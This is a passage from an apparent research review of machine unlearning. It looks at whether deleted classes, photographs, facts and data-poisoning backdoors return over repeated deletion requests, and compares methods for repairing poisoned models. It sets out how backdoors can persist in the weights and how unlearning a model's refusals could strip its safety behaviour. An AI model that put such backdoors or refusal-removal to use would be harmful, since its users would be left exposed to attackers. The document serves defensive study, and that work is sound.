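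In the example, the changes to a are −0.6 and +0.5. Their sum is negative, so CATA keeps only −0.6. Both changes to b are negative, and their average is −0.35. Applying these changes at full strength gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.65, with a bed score of 0.73 and a crab score of 0.90, so the network recognises neither. Simple averaging would change a by only −0.05 and leave the bed score at 1.28.

Lin and colleagues tested CATA on versions of CLIP, deleting five ImageNet classes one at a time: tailed frog, diamondback, barn spider, briard and Dungeness crab. With simple averaging, accuracy on the tailed frog fell from 64% to 0% in round 1 but rose to 16% by round 5. With CATA, it stayed at 0%. Final accuracy on the retained classes was 54.3% with CATA, compared with 57.8% with simple averaging and 59.4% for the original model.

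That comparison doesn't show that conflicts alone caused the return, because averaging five vectors also dilutes each one to a fifth of its strength. CATA divides only by the number of requests that changed a given weight in the dominant direction, so it weakens old deletions less. Dilution would also explain why simple averaging left the newest class, Dungeness crab, at 34% right after its deletion, while CATA left it at 2%.

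Lin and colleagues measure persistence as the average change in each class's accuracy between its own deletion and the end of the sequence. Their reported values match an average of absolute changes, so a further drop counts the same as a recovery. Fine-tuning scored 5.2 on the smaller ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Accuracy fell further for three of the five classes, by 16, 2 and 4 points, and rose by 4 points for another. The fifth was deleted in the final round, so it had no time to change. On average, the model recognised the classes less well by the end, though fine-tuning had never removed most of them properly.

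The largest return in these tests is also misleading, because the model had probably started to label almost everything a tailed frog. After five rounds of a method called LIP, accuracy on the tailed frog rose from 0% to 74%, but accuracy over all 1,000 classes was about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Gradient ascent, which had the worst reversal in Park and colleagues' tests, showed almost none here. No class finished more than two points above its level just after deletion, although retained accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Reversal evidently depends on the model and the settings as well as the method.

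CATA was less stable on CIFAR-100. In the larger of two CLIP models, accuracy on beds fell from 90% to 0% in round 1, rose to 26% after the next deletion, stayed near 25% for two more rounds and ended at 4%. The persistence score compares only the first and last rounds, so it does not reflect the higher accuracy in the three rounds between them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that CATA offers no formal guarantee of deletion and that they tested only the removal of whole classes. A provider that uses CATA must also keep the original weights, which would still contain the backdoor if the deleted data were poisoned.

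### Photographs that reappear in image generators

People more often want a provider to remove particular photographs than a whole class, and deleted photographs can come back too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and they sometimes memorise training images closely enough to reproduce them. An earlier benchmark for diffusion models, *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), reported a similar "rebound" when developers erased artistic styles one after another.

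Kim and colleagues deleted up to 300 photographs, one at a time, from a model trained on celebrity faces. After each deletion, they compared the photograph with the model's reconstruction of it, using a similarity score designed to detect copies. They counted a photograph as forgotten if its score was below 0.7, and as having reappeared if its score was below 0.7 at first but not after the last deletion. They never reused a deleted photograph in an update or tried to restore one.

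| Method | 50 deletions | 100 deletions | 200 deletions | 300 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 26.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| Forward KL-constrained unlearning | 0.7% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 24.7% | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

The figures are the share of initially forgotten photographs that had reappeared by the end, averaged over three runs. The share grew with the length of the sequence for every method, including Kim and colleagues' own, LASTING. The exact values are less certain, since the standard deviation for forward KL-constrained unlearning at 300 deletions was 32 points, larger than the average. The share also varied with the choice of photographs, and EraseDiff's ranged from 7% to 41% across three sets of targets after 200 deletions.

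Checking only at the end also misses photographs that return for a while and then disappear. In one run of 300 deletions with SISS, 29 photographs were back at the end, and another 41 had returned earlier but disappeared again. A provider that released a new model after every request would have released versions that could reproduce those 41.

Deleting a photograph more thoroughly did not make the deletion last. Kim and colleagues gave SISS more training steps per deletion, roughly matching LASTING's computing time. The average similarity just after deletion fell from 0.28 to 0.07, but the share of photographs that reappeared after 300 deletions rose from 9.7% to 31.0%. Each setting was run only once, though the gap was already large at 200 deletions. The extra steps may have pushed the model further from each photograph in ways that later updates could easily reverse.

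To find out which photographs would return, Kim and colleagues looked at slightly altered versions of them. They searched a small neighbourhood around each deleted photograph for the version that the model could denoise most accurately. If L₀ is the model's error on the photograph itself and L_min is the lowest error nearby, then

recovery accessibility = (L₀ − L_min) / L₀.

If the error is 0.10 on the photograph and 0.06 on a nearby version, the accessibility is 0.4. The model handles the exact photograph badly but still handles something close to it well. Photographs with higher accessibility were more likely to reappear over the next 30 deletions. When one photograph that returned was compared with one that did not, the one that returned had the higher accessibility 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method. The association held after Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity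 score just after deletion, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

LASTING applies this finding. At each training step, it searches for the nearby version that the model denoises best and unlearns that version in place of the original photograph. In a test with 200 deletions, 2.5% of photographs reappeared with LASTING and 5.5% with ordinary SISS, but 23.7% did when Kim and colleagues chose the nearby versions at random instead. LASTING took 16 minutes per photograph, or 80 hours for 300 deletions, compared with just over four minutes per photograph for SISS.

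The same problem occurred in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. After 30 deletions, the reappearance rate was 22% for SISS and 31% for EraseDiff, but only 7% for ReTrack and 6% for LASTING. Slightly more targets were forgotten at the end with ReTrack than with LASTING.

### Later deletions that work less well

Repeated unlearning can also make each new deletion less effective. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured this in *AMUN* on CIFAR-10, with five successive requests to delete 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. For each deleted image, their method finds a very similar version that the network already misclassifies. It then fine-tunes the network on that version with the wrong label, which lowers the network's confidence in its prediction for the original image.

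They judged each deletion with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training data. After a good deletion, the deleted images should look like images the network has never seen. AMUN came closer to this than the other methods at every step, but the deletions became less effective as requests accumulated.

When the provider trained on the retain set during each update, unlearning became less effective because images that somebody would ask to delete in round 5, for example, were still in the retain set during rounds 1 to 4. Each of those updates trained the network on them again and made it more confident about them. When the provider had no access to the retain set, effectiveness fell because each update used only a small sample of images, which made the network less accurate. For that case, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest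 saving up requests and processing them together.

Park and colleagues' age-group test fits the first explanation. Just after SCRUB deleted the first 20 people, the network's accuracy on them was 76.5%, close to a retrained model's. For the people deleted in rounds 2 and 3, accuracy was 99.6% and 100%, compared with about 72% after retraining, so SCRUB was no longer forgetting newly deleted people. Plausible causes include extra training on those people and settings that Park and colleagues had tuned only for round 1.

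These results concern deletions that fail from the start rather than the return of something already forgotten. They would still matter to a provider who discovers poison late, because every earlier update that used the retain set would have trained the model further on the poison.

### From classes and photographs to triggers

None of these experiments includes a trigger. They measure whether a model can recognise a class or a person, reproduce a style or a photograph, or reveal that an image was in its training data. The results would apply to the yellow-square backdoor only if the first deletion left part of the backdoor in the weights and a later, unrelated update strengthened it again.

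The first condition is plausible because NegGrad's second update restored classes without using any images of them. But the result may depend on how the provider deals with the trigger. I-BAU and similar defences teach the network the correct answer for altered images, and the effect of this could last longer than that of pushing the network away from the poisoned ones.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what the later request deletes. Deleting holiday photographs may have little effect on the weights that link a yellow square to "speed limit". Deleting photographs of stop signs seems riskier, because if the update pushes the network away from "stop", it raises the probability of other labels, including "speed limit", on similar images. Deleting photographs of speed-limit signs might do the opposite. Neither prediction has been tested yet.

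Forgotten classes may also return more easily than backdoor triggers. A network that still has to recognise sofas and tables keeps many of the features it needs to recognise beds. Training on clean photographs of traffic signs does not similarly reinforce a network's response to yellow squares, but it does not correct that response either, so whatever remains of the backdoor could persist unnoticed.

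SAFER's protection might be weaker against a backdoor, too. SAFER works best when the deleted label disappears from the task, but a provider that deletes the poisoned images still needs the network to recognise speed-limit signs. The label also remained in the age-group test, where SAFER's results drifted away from those of retraining.

To test this directly, researchers would plant the backdoor, delete every poisoned image in round 1 and confirm that the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen. They would then process a series of unrelated deletion requests and measure ASR after each one. Deleting all the poison first would ensure that the network could not relearn the backdoor from poisoned images in the retain set. The researchers would also need a retrained network for comparison at every round, since knowledge erosion alone would make the network misread some stop signs as "speed limit".

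Even a partial return would be enough to cause harm. If ASR returned to only 16%, the level that SalUn's deleted classes reached after one more round, the network would still misread about one in six stop signs that carry a yellow square.

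## Repeated deletion requests in language models

Deleted facts might return in language models as deleted classes and photographs did in image models, but fewer studies have looked for this, and most measure something else. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) identify two separate risks of fine-tuning a language model for one request after another: removed knowledge may reappear, and general ability may decline. The return of harmful behaviour is a third problem, because a model can recall a deleted phone number without doing anything an attacker wanted. A model can also get worse at arithmetic without recalling any deleted fact. Loss of ability can hide the other two problems, as knowledge erosion can in image classifiers.

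### An erased fact that partly returned

The most direct test of reversal is a small study, *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, July 2026). Schessl erased three facts in turn from each of three language models and checked the first fact again after each later edit. The facts were that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the Colosseum is in Rome and the pancreas makes insulin. Schessl used AI Engram, an existing method that finds the patterns of activity that sentences about a fact produce in each layer, then subtracts the part of the weights that responds to them. Schessl repeated this calculation on the current model before every edit, as a provider would if deletion requests arrived over time.

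The test measured the model's loss on a sentence not used in the edits. A loss of L means the model gives each token of the right answer a probability of about e^−L. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss for the Eiffel Tower was 0.05 before any edit, a probability of 95%. It rose to 8.91 when Schessl erased the fact, then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and 4.85 after the insulin edit. By then the right answer was almost 60 times as likely as just after the erasure, but its probability was still below 1%.

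The other two models gave weaker results. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose further after the Colosseum edit, then fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin edit. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had barely learned the fact before the edits (its loss was about 6), and later edits moved the loss by only about 0.3 in either direction. Schessl ran the sequence once per model. A second run would give the same numbers because the procedure involves no randomness, but Schessl tested only one set of six facts, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the choice of facts.

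The return was also clearest in Qwen2-0.5B, the model that the edits had damaged most. The same edit strength changed its weights by 81% of their original size, compared with about a third in the other two models. After that much damage, a falling loss might mean that the model was giving more probability to city names in general. Testing a wrong answer, such as "Madrid", alongside the right one would help to check this. The experiment does show that an erased fact's score can change substantially without further edits to that fact, so a single check after deletion is unreliable.

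### Hundreds of requests

Over longer sequences, the more common result is a general breakdown in the model's performance. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to process 100 deletion requests on Llama-3-8B. One request did little harm, but after 25 in a row, accuracy had dropped sharply on both the deleted and the retained data.

For longer tests, they had GPT-4o write 600 short texts containing invented personal details, imitation copyrighted material and "harmful" content, which here means things like rumours. They trained one copy of each model on all the texts and another only on the texts to be kept, as a substitute for full retraining. Their main score, Forget Degree, is

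F.D. = max(0, 1 − |F/F* − 1|),

where F measures how well the unlearned model answers questions about the deleted texts, and F* is the same measure for the substitute. If F* is 0.4, a model with F = 0.4 scores 1, and models with F = 0.3 or F = 0.5 both score 0.75. A model with F = 0 scores 0, and so does one with F = 0.8. A Forget Degree of zero can therefore mean that the model remembers everything or that it can't answer anything. Retain Utility applies the same formula to the retained texts.

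| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Forget Degree, 60 requests | Forget Degree, 300 requests | Retain Utility, 60 requests | Retain Utility, 300 requests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on retained texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent plus retained texts | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
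| NPO | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO plus a penalty for drifting | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

The last two columns give accuracy after 300 requests. MMLU questions have four options, so the model's accuracy after gradient ascent is no better than guessing, and its Forget Degree of zero reflects this collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, took longer to collapse, with a Forget Degree of 0.62 after 60 requests and zero by 180. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is similar to gradient ascent, but its updates weaken as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. It preserved most of the model's general ability but little of what the model had learned from the retained texts.

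When gradient ascent was combined with training on the retained texts, both scores were near zero after 60 requests but around 0.5 after 300, which suggests that the model broke down early and later partly recovered. Its answers about the deleted texts probably improved too, but it is unclear from the scores whether deleted knowledge returned or the model only regained the ability to make sensible guesses, which the substitute also had.

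FIT, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, treats each request in three steps:

1. It splits the text into chunks and looks for similar chunks in earlier requests. If a chunk is similar, FIT checks whether removing it changes the model's loss on the request, and skips it if the change is small. This avoids pushing down the same common words again and again.
2. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. For a request with low sensitivity, FIT trains the model on random labels, which is an aggressive method. It uses NPO for medium sensitivity and NPO with a penalty for drifting for high sensitivity.
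3. It switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to the request.

The choice of algorithm in the second step made the largest difference. Without that choice, Forget Degree after 300 requests fell from 0.73 to 0.14 and accuracy on school maths fell to 14%. FIT also did some damage, since Qwen3-14B scored 74% in maths after 300 requests, compared with 85% for its substitute.

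Xu and colleagues then tried to bring back what FIT had removed. They fine-tuned the unlearned Llama-3-8B on retained texts, unrelated texts and a mixture of the two, but never on the deleted texts. They also rounded its weights to four bits, a common compression method that can undo small changes to a model. FIT had the highest Forget Degree after the mixed fine-tuning and after the rounding, and was competitive after the other two rounds of fine-tuning. Gradient ascent's score stayed near zero throughout, since a collapsed model has little to recover.

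These tests are relevant to reversal because many unlearning updates also train on retained data. But they are run after the last request, and Forget Degree gives one number for each stage, so a text deleted in request 10 could return by request 200 without anyone noticing. FIT's first step also requires a provider removing poison to keep earlier requests, or at least numerical summaries of them, after promising to delete that data. The filter in this step is a problem too, because it is meant to skip near-copies, and poisoned samples tend to be near-copies.

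### Shorter sequences with mixed results

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) processed four deletion requests in a row on MUSE-News, a benchmark made from news articles. They started with SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, and then added their own term, CLReg, which pushes the model's internal representations of the deleted texts away from those of the retained texts.

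| Measure | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO with CLReg | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO with CLReg | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

With SimNPO alone, forgetting grew stronger while retained knowledge fell by 37%. This loss of knowledge could explain why forgetting seemed to strengthen rather than reverse. The forgetting score measures how far the model has moved from its original answers towards those of a retrained model, and is capped at 1 even if the model moves further, so a model that is losing its knowledge of news articles in general will score well. With CLReg, the model kept nearly all its retained knowledge, but each new deletion worked less well than the one before, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny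 and colleagues found for image classifiers.

Tang and Khanna scored each deletion in turn and did not separately retest the earlier articles. Their figures therefore measure how well new deletions work and how much the model loses along the way, but not whether the articles from request 1 had become easier to recall by request 4.

The most encouraging result comes from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DareU, trains a classifier to guess which data owner's material an answer draws on. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the language model for answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the owner who withdrew. This encourages gibberish less than gradient ascent does, since gradient ascent rewards gibberish for making the original answer unlikely.

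Lu and colleagues tested DareU on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. When they deleted 400 pairs at once from Llama-2-7B, the overlap between the model's answers and the deleted ones fell from 0.91 to 0.41, close to the 0.38 of a model retrained without those pairs. A retrained model's answers still overlap because it can copy the wording of the question. They then deleted the same 400 pairs in five rounds of 80. The overlap stayed close to the level after retraining, and the model kept a reasonable score on the retained authors.

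A large, general return of deleted answers seems unlikely in that test, but Lu and colleagues do not track the first 80 questions separately through the later rounds, so a smaller reversal could go unnoticed. When they fine-tuned DareU's model and a retrained model on the forget set, DareU's model relearned the deleted answers faster, so some trace of the answers had evidently survived.

### Why the order of training matters

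Two models that learn and delete the same things can still end up different if the deletions happen in a different order. When Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3-0.6B, the model's loss on the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. In all three models, the order mattered more for this pair of Paris landmarks than for the Eiffel Tower paired with an unrelated fact about the Python programming language.

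Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved that a similar effect occurs in linear regression when the model has more weights than it needs to fit the data. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, while another trains on B and then on A. Each stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where θ is the list of weights, and X and y are that stage's inputs and answers. The term with μ keeps the weights close to θ_prev, the weights from the stage before, so the two models finish with different weights.

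Both models then unlearn the same k examples, with inputs X_U and answers y_U, by gradient ascent with step size η. Each step adds (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights. If one subtracts one model's update from the other's, y_U cancels. After t steps, the difference between their weights is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U and I is the identity matrix.

The difference between the two models grows by a fixed proportion at every step in directions that the forget set involves, and stays the same in all others. At 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The models' predictions also diverge exponentially, so the two models cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

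The theorem applies to methods that use only gradients from the forget set and ignore how the model was trained. It doesn't cover methods that also train on the retain set, or schemes like SISA that prepare for deletion in advance. It also describes long runs of gradient ascent. Because that objective has no upper bound, a long enough run would move almost any model away from the retrained one, so the practical question is whether training order matters in a short run.

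Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, answering questions about TOFU's invented authors, solving maths problems and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then made the models unlearn the refusals in one pass over the data, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

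With gradient ascent, the change in maths accuracy differed between training orders by 24 percentage points in Llama-2-13B and by 28 in Qwen2.5-14B. The amount of forgetting also varied with training order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when refusals were trained first but by only 2.9 when they were trained last. Refusals learned last were the hardest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect.

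They reordered training stages and did not process a series of deletions. But each completed deletion becomes part of a model's history, so the result of round 5 probably depends on rounds 1 to 4, as it did in Schessl's edits. The recency effect may also matter for poison. If an attacker's samples arrive in the latest batch of fine-tuning data, a method that uses only the forget set might remove them less thoroughly than older samples.

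### Suppressed knowledge and how it returns

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that it can take little to bring back facts that unlearning has only suppressed. They used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten TOFU authors from a small model, Phi-1.5. They then fine-tuned it on some of those questions and answers, leaving out every one that mentioned a particular book by each author.

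One of these authors had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Before unlearning, the model could complete a list that began with the first title, but afterwards it made up a title, "Tensor Law". Fine-tuning on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine" restored "Le Petit Sultan". In a similar test, Llama-2-7B recovered the name "Hermione Granger" from passages of Harry Potter that contained neither word. Hu and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning text was not enough to reveal the missing names, so the model must have retained them after unlearning.

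This worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in one image generator, where extra unlearning steps made deleted photographs more likely to reappear. The two results may be compatible, because heavy gradient ascent damages a language model broadly, which makes everything harder to recover, including the deleted facts.

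An attacker did the fine-tuning in this scenario, but a provider could do something similar by accident when an update trains the model on the retain set. If one person withdraws their messages and a friend does not, the friend's messages stay in the retain set, and training on them may bring back what the model learned from the withdrawn ones.

Fine-tuning a model on one part of a deleted set can restore the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that this happens because ordinary unlearning adds a single "inhibitor", a mechanism that suppresses all the deleted knowledge together. Fine-tuning on any part of that knowledge would then disable the inhibitor and restore all of it.

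Layered Unlearning, a method built to test this, should create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into folds A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If the explanation is right, relearning C should disable only the inhibitor from the last stage, leaving A suppressed by the earlier ones, while relearning A should disable all of them.

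Qian and colleagues applied this to Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Their base method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on the material to be forgotten. They retrained the model on one fold and tested it on the others, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Fold relearned | Fold tested | Accuracy with RMU | Accuracy with layered RMU |
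|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% |
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% |

As predicted, relearning C after layering restored almost nothing of A, while relearning A restored B and C about as much as before or more. The protection was weaker when Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions. Relearning C this way raised accuracy on A to 36% with layering and 50% without. With SimNPO as the base method, layering helped in both directions, though less consistently. The experiments support the idea of separate inhibitors but don't identify them inside the model.

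A series of deletion requests shares some of the structure of Layered Unlearning. When the provider unlearns A, the data in B and C are still in the retain set, so training favours suppressing A alone. In the next round, Layered Unlearning suppresses A again along with B, but a provider that has honoured the first request no longer has A's data and cannot do this. Later updates therefore don't reinforce any inhibitor the first round created, and they may weaken it.

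### Forgotten facts and harmful behaviour

Dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour are different. A model can know how a virus spreads but refuse to help someone misuse that knowledge, and a backdoored model can insult a user without any special knowledge. The WMDP tests measure knowledge. Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by having the model write full answers. One answer about influenza scored 8 for relevance before unlearning, 1 after unlearning, and 8 again after fine-tuning on two public articles. New training caused this return of harmful output, so it isn't evidence about later deletions.

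Yu and colleagues also examined unsafe answers directly. They taught Llama-3.2-3B two compliant answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, varying the order of the three. Then they made the model unlearn one of the compliant answers. In four of the six orders, only the deleted answer became less likely, and the other compliant answer stayed available. In the remaining two, both became less likely than the refusal. A provider that tested only the deleted answer would have judged all six deletions successful.

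The forget set in their main experiment consisted of refusals, so unlearning made safe responses less likely. A request to delete safety examples could therefore do harm even if the method worked perfectly, and an attacker might submit one on purpose.

None of these studies planted a trigger and measured its attack success rate after a series of unrelated deletions. Their results for facts may not carry over to backdoors. Hu and colleagues recovered missing names through related text, but clean data contains hardly any text related to a trigger made of three nonsense words. It may contain plenty of text related to the behaviour the trigger causes. Training on ordinary examples of helpfulness, for example, could make a model more willing to comply with unsafe requests without restoring its response to the trigger. Measuring only compliance would not distinguish this from the return of the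 backdoor, so a test would have to compare prompts with and without the trigger.

One way to avoid reversal is to leave the weights unchanged. Pan and Wang's method, ICCU, turns each request into written rules about what to refuse and adds them to a list that the system checks when a user asks a question. A new rule cannot undo an old one. After three requests covering dangerous biology, computer security and chemistry, a filter using Qwen3-14B refused 94% to 96% of questions on those subjects and 3% of general-knowledge questions. But everything the model learned is still in its weights, and because the rules work by topic, a rule about dangerous chemistry will not stop a backdoor triggered by three odd words in a question about cooking.

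## The view that undetected poison survives and returns

When a backdoor reappears after several rounds of deletion, the simplest explanation may be that the provider never removed it. On this view, a low attack success rate (ASR) may mean only that the model has stopped responding to the trigger for now. Poisoned images that nobody found may still be in the retain set, where the next update will train on them again. Even if the provider finds them all, unlearning them may leave part of the backdoor in the weights.

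### Poison in the retain set

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) named the task of removing the influence of manipulated data after identifying only a small part of it. They expect developers to find, at best, a representative sample of the bad data. Developers may prefer updating a model to withdrawing it, because training was expensive and people are using it.

Most unlearning methods are poorly suited to this task because they are designed to preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set. Suppose the traffic-sign network had 10,000 training photographs, including the attacker's 500, and the provider has found 100 of those. The forget set then has 100 images and the retain set has 9,900. The retain set still includes the attacker's other 400 images, in which a stop sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", and the method treats those labels as correct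 information to preserve.

SCRUB, the teacher-student method, pushes the student away from the teacher's answers only on the 100 discovered images. For the other 400, which are in the retain set, both the teacher's answer and the label are "speed limit", so SCRUB trains the student to keep giving that answer. If SCRUB makes three passes over the forget set and five over the retain set, the student trains on 300 examples that weaken the backdoor and 2,000 that strengthen it.

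The retained images also pull harder on the weights as the forgetting succeeds. The slope of the usual training loss with respect to the score for the labelled answer is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. At p = 0.98, the slope has a size of 0.02, so the 400 images barely affect the weights. If a pass over the forget set lowers p to 0.30, the size rises to 0.70, and the same images pull 35 times as hard. Pushing more strongly against the backdoor therefore makes the next pass over the retain set undo more of the forgetting.

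Unrelated deletion requests add to the exposure. If the provider processes 20 of them with five passes each over the retain set, the network trains on yellow squares labelled "speed limit" another 40,000 times. Retraining from scratch without the 100 discovered images has the same weakness.

Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added a small patch of white pixels to 100, 500 or 1,000 training images, labelled them all as one class, and gave each unlearning method 10% to 100% of those images to remove. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) report in *Potion* that SCRUB and a related method, Bad Teacher, did not have even limited success unless the provider had found at least 80% of the poison. In the traffic-sign example, that would mean finding at least 400 of the 500 images.

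SSD, which shrinks weights that matter mainly to the forget set, was the only method that removed much of the backdoor when less of the poison had been identified. It also lowered the models' accuracy by 5.68 points on average and sometimes by as much as 20.

### Repairing the weights without retraining

SSD avoids re-teaching because it never trains on the retain set. It estimates how important each weight θᵢ is to the forget set (I_F,i) and to the whole training set (I_D,i). When I_F,i > α · I_D,i, it multiplies the weight by

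β = min(λ · I_D,i / I_F,i, 1).

Here α determines how unequal the two importances must be before SSD acts, and λ determines how far it shrinks the weight.

Suppose a weight responds only to yellow squares, with an importance of 12 for poisoned images and 0 for all others. Poisoned images make up 5% of the training set, so the weight's average importance across the set is 0.6, and the ratio is 20. With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD shrinks the weight to one-twentieth of its size. The 400 undiscovered images lower the ratio by raising the average, but not by enough to prevent this. For a weight that responds only to the poison, the ratio is one divided by the poisoned share of the data. It would be 500 if the attacker had poisoned 0.2% of the images, so SSD should separate such weights more easily when the attack is small.

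Schoepf and colleagues attribute SSD's damage to errors in the importance estimates. If a weight's estimated importance for the training set is wrongly close to zero, the weight appears to matter only for the poison, and SSD shrinks it even though the model depends on it. Their method, Potion, instead estimates importance from how strongly each weight affects the length of the model's output vector. An earlier version of SSD used the squared length, which produces more estimates near zero.

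Potion also needs a rule for when to stop, and accuracy on the retain set is a misleading guide. Once the network correctly recognises the 400 undiscovered images as stop signs, its outputs don't match the attacker's labels, so measured accuracy falls by about four points even though the network has improved. A provider relying on that figure would wrongly conclude that unlearning had damaged the network.

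Potion therefore monitors only the discovered poison. It applies stronger and stronger shrinking until the model's accuracy on the attacker's labels falls below 20% of its starting value. The threshold is above zero because, with ten classes, about one in ten poisoned images already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, and a model can reach zero only by misclassifying those images.

The next table shows how often each model correctly classified test images containing the trigger, as a percentage of the rate for a model retrained without any poison. The figures are averages over tests in which the provider had found 10% to 100% of the poison, except in the row for a single discovered sample.

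| Data and trigger | No repair | Retraining without the discovered poison | SSD | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, white pixels | 18.2% | 40.7% | 83.4% | 93.7% |
| The same, with only one poisoned sample found | 18.2% | 19.5% | 18.2% | 68.0% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), fixed patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
| Imagenette, faint waves across the image | 14.3% | 26.2% | 28.8% | 80.8% |
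| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 74.7% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 68.1% | 70.8% |

On CIFAR, Potion lowered accuracy by 1.41 points and SSD by 5.68. Potion's results also varied much less across the different amounts of poison and shares of it found, with a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 14 for SSD and 32 for retraining. In the Imagenette and ImageNet rows, SSD also uses Potion's stopping rule, so the two methods differ only in how they estimate importance. The patch in a random corner was a weak attack, since the model classified more than half of the triggered images correctly even before repair.

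The wave pattern was the hardest trigger to remove, and even Potion left a good part of the damage. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a separate patch uses its own weights, while a pattern spread over the whole image becomes entangled with the features the model uses to recognise objects.

Potion also needs the poisoned samples to have something in common. In another test by Goel and colleagues, half the images in each of two classes had the other class's label, with no trigger. No method solved this without a complete list of the mislabelled images. The model memorises such errors one at a time, so finding some of them gives no information about which weights hold the rest.

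Some attackers also make their poisoned images hard to find. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses influence functions to unlearn poison, includes one such attack, Witches' Brew. Its poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a provider looking for wrong labels would miss all of them.

Potion repairs the model but leaves the undiscovered poisoned images in the training data. If the provider handles the next deletion request by fine-tuning on the retain set, the network trains on those images again. Schoepf and colleagues did not test a second round, but the risk follows from their explanation of why SCRUB fails. To prevent this, a provider would have to run Potion after each of these updates or use only methods that never train on the retain set.

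### When the provider finds all the poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods using every poisoned sample as the forget set, so any failure must come from what the update left in the weights.

They tested eight methods, including fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD. Each could use up to 10% of the computing time of the original training, and some tests allowed only 4%, 6% or 8%. The models were a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

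Only one of their four attacks was a backdoor in the usual sense. They changed the training data so that GPT-2 would answer "Disney" when a review contained that word, whatever the reviewer thought of the film. None of the methods they applied removed it. No method fully countered Witches' Brew either, which they used to make ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen test image. Gradient ascent helped somewhat, but it lowered general accuracy by well over 10%. The attack itself worked on only about 30% of the images they chose.

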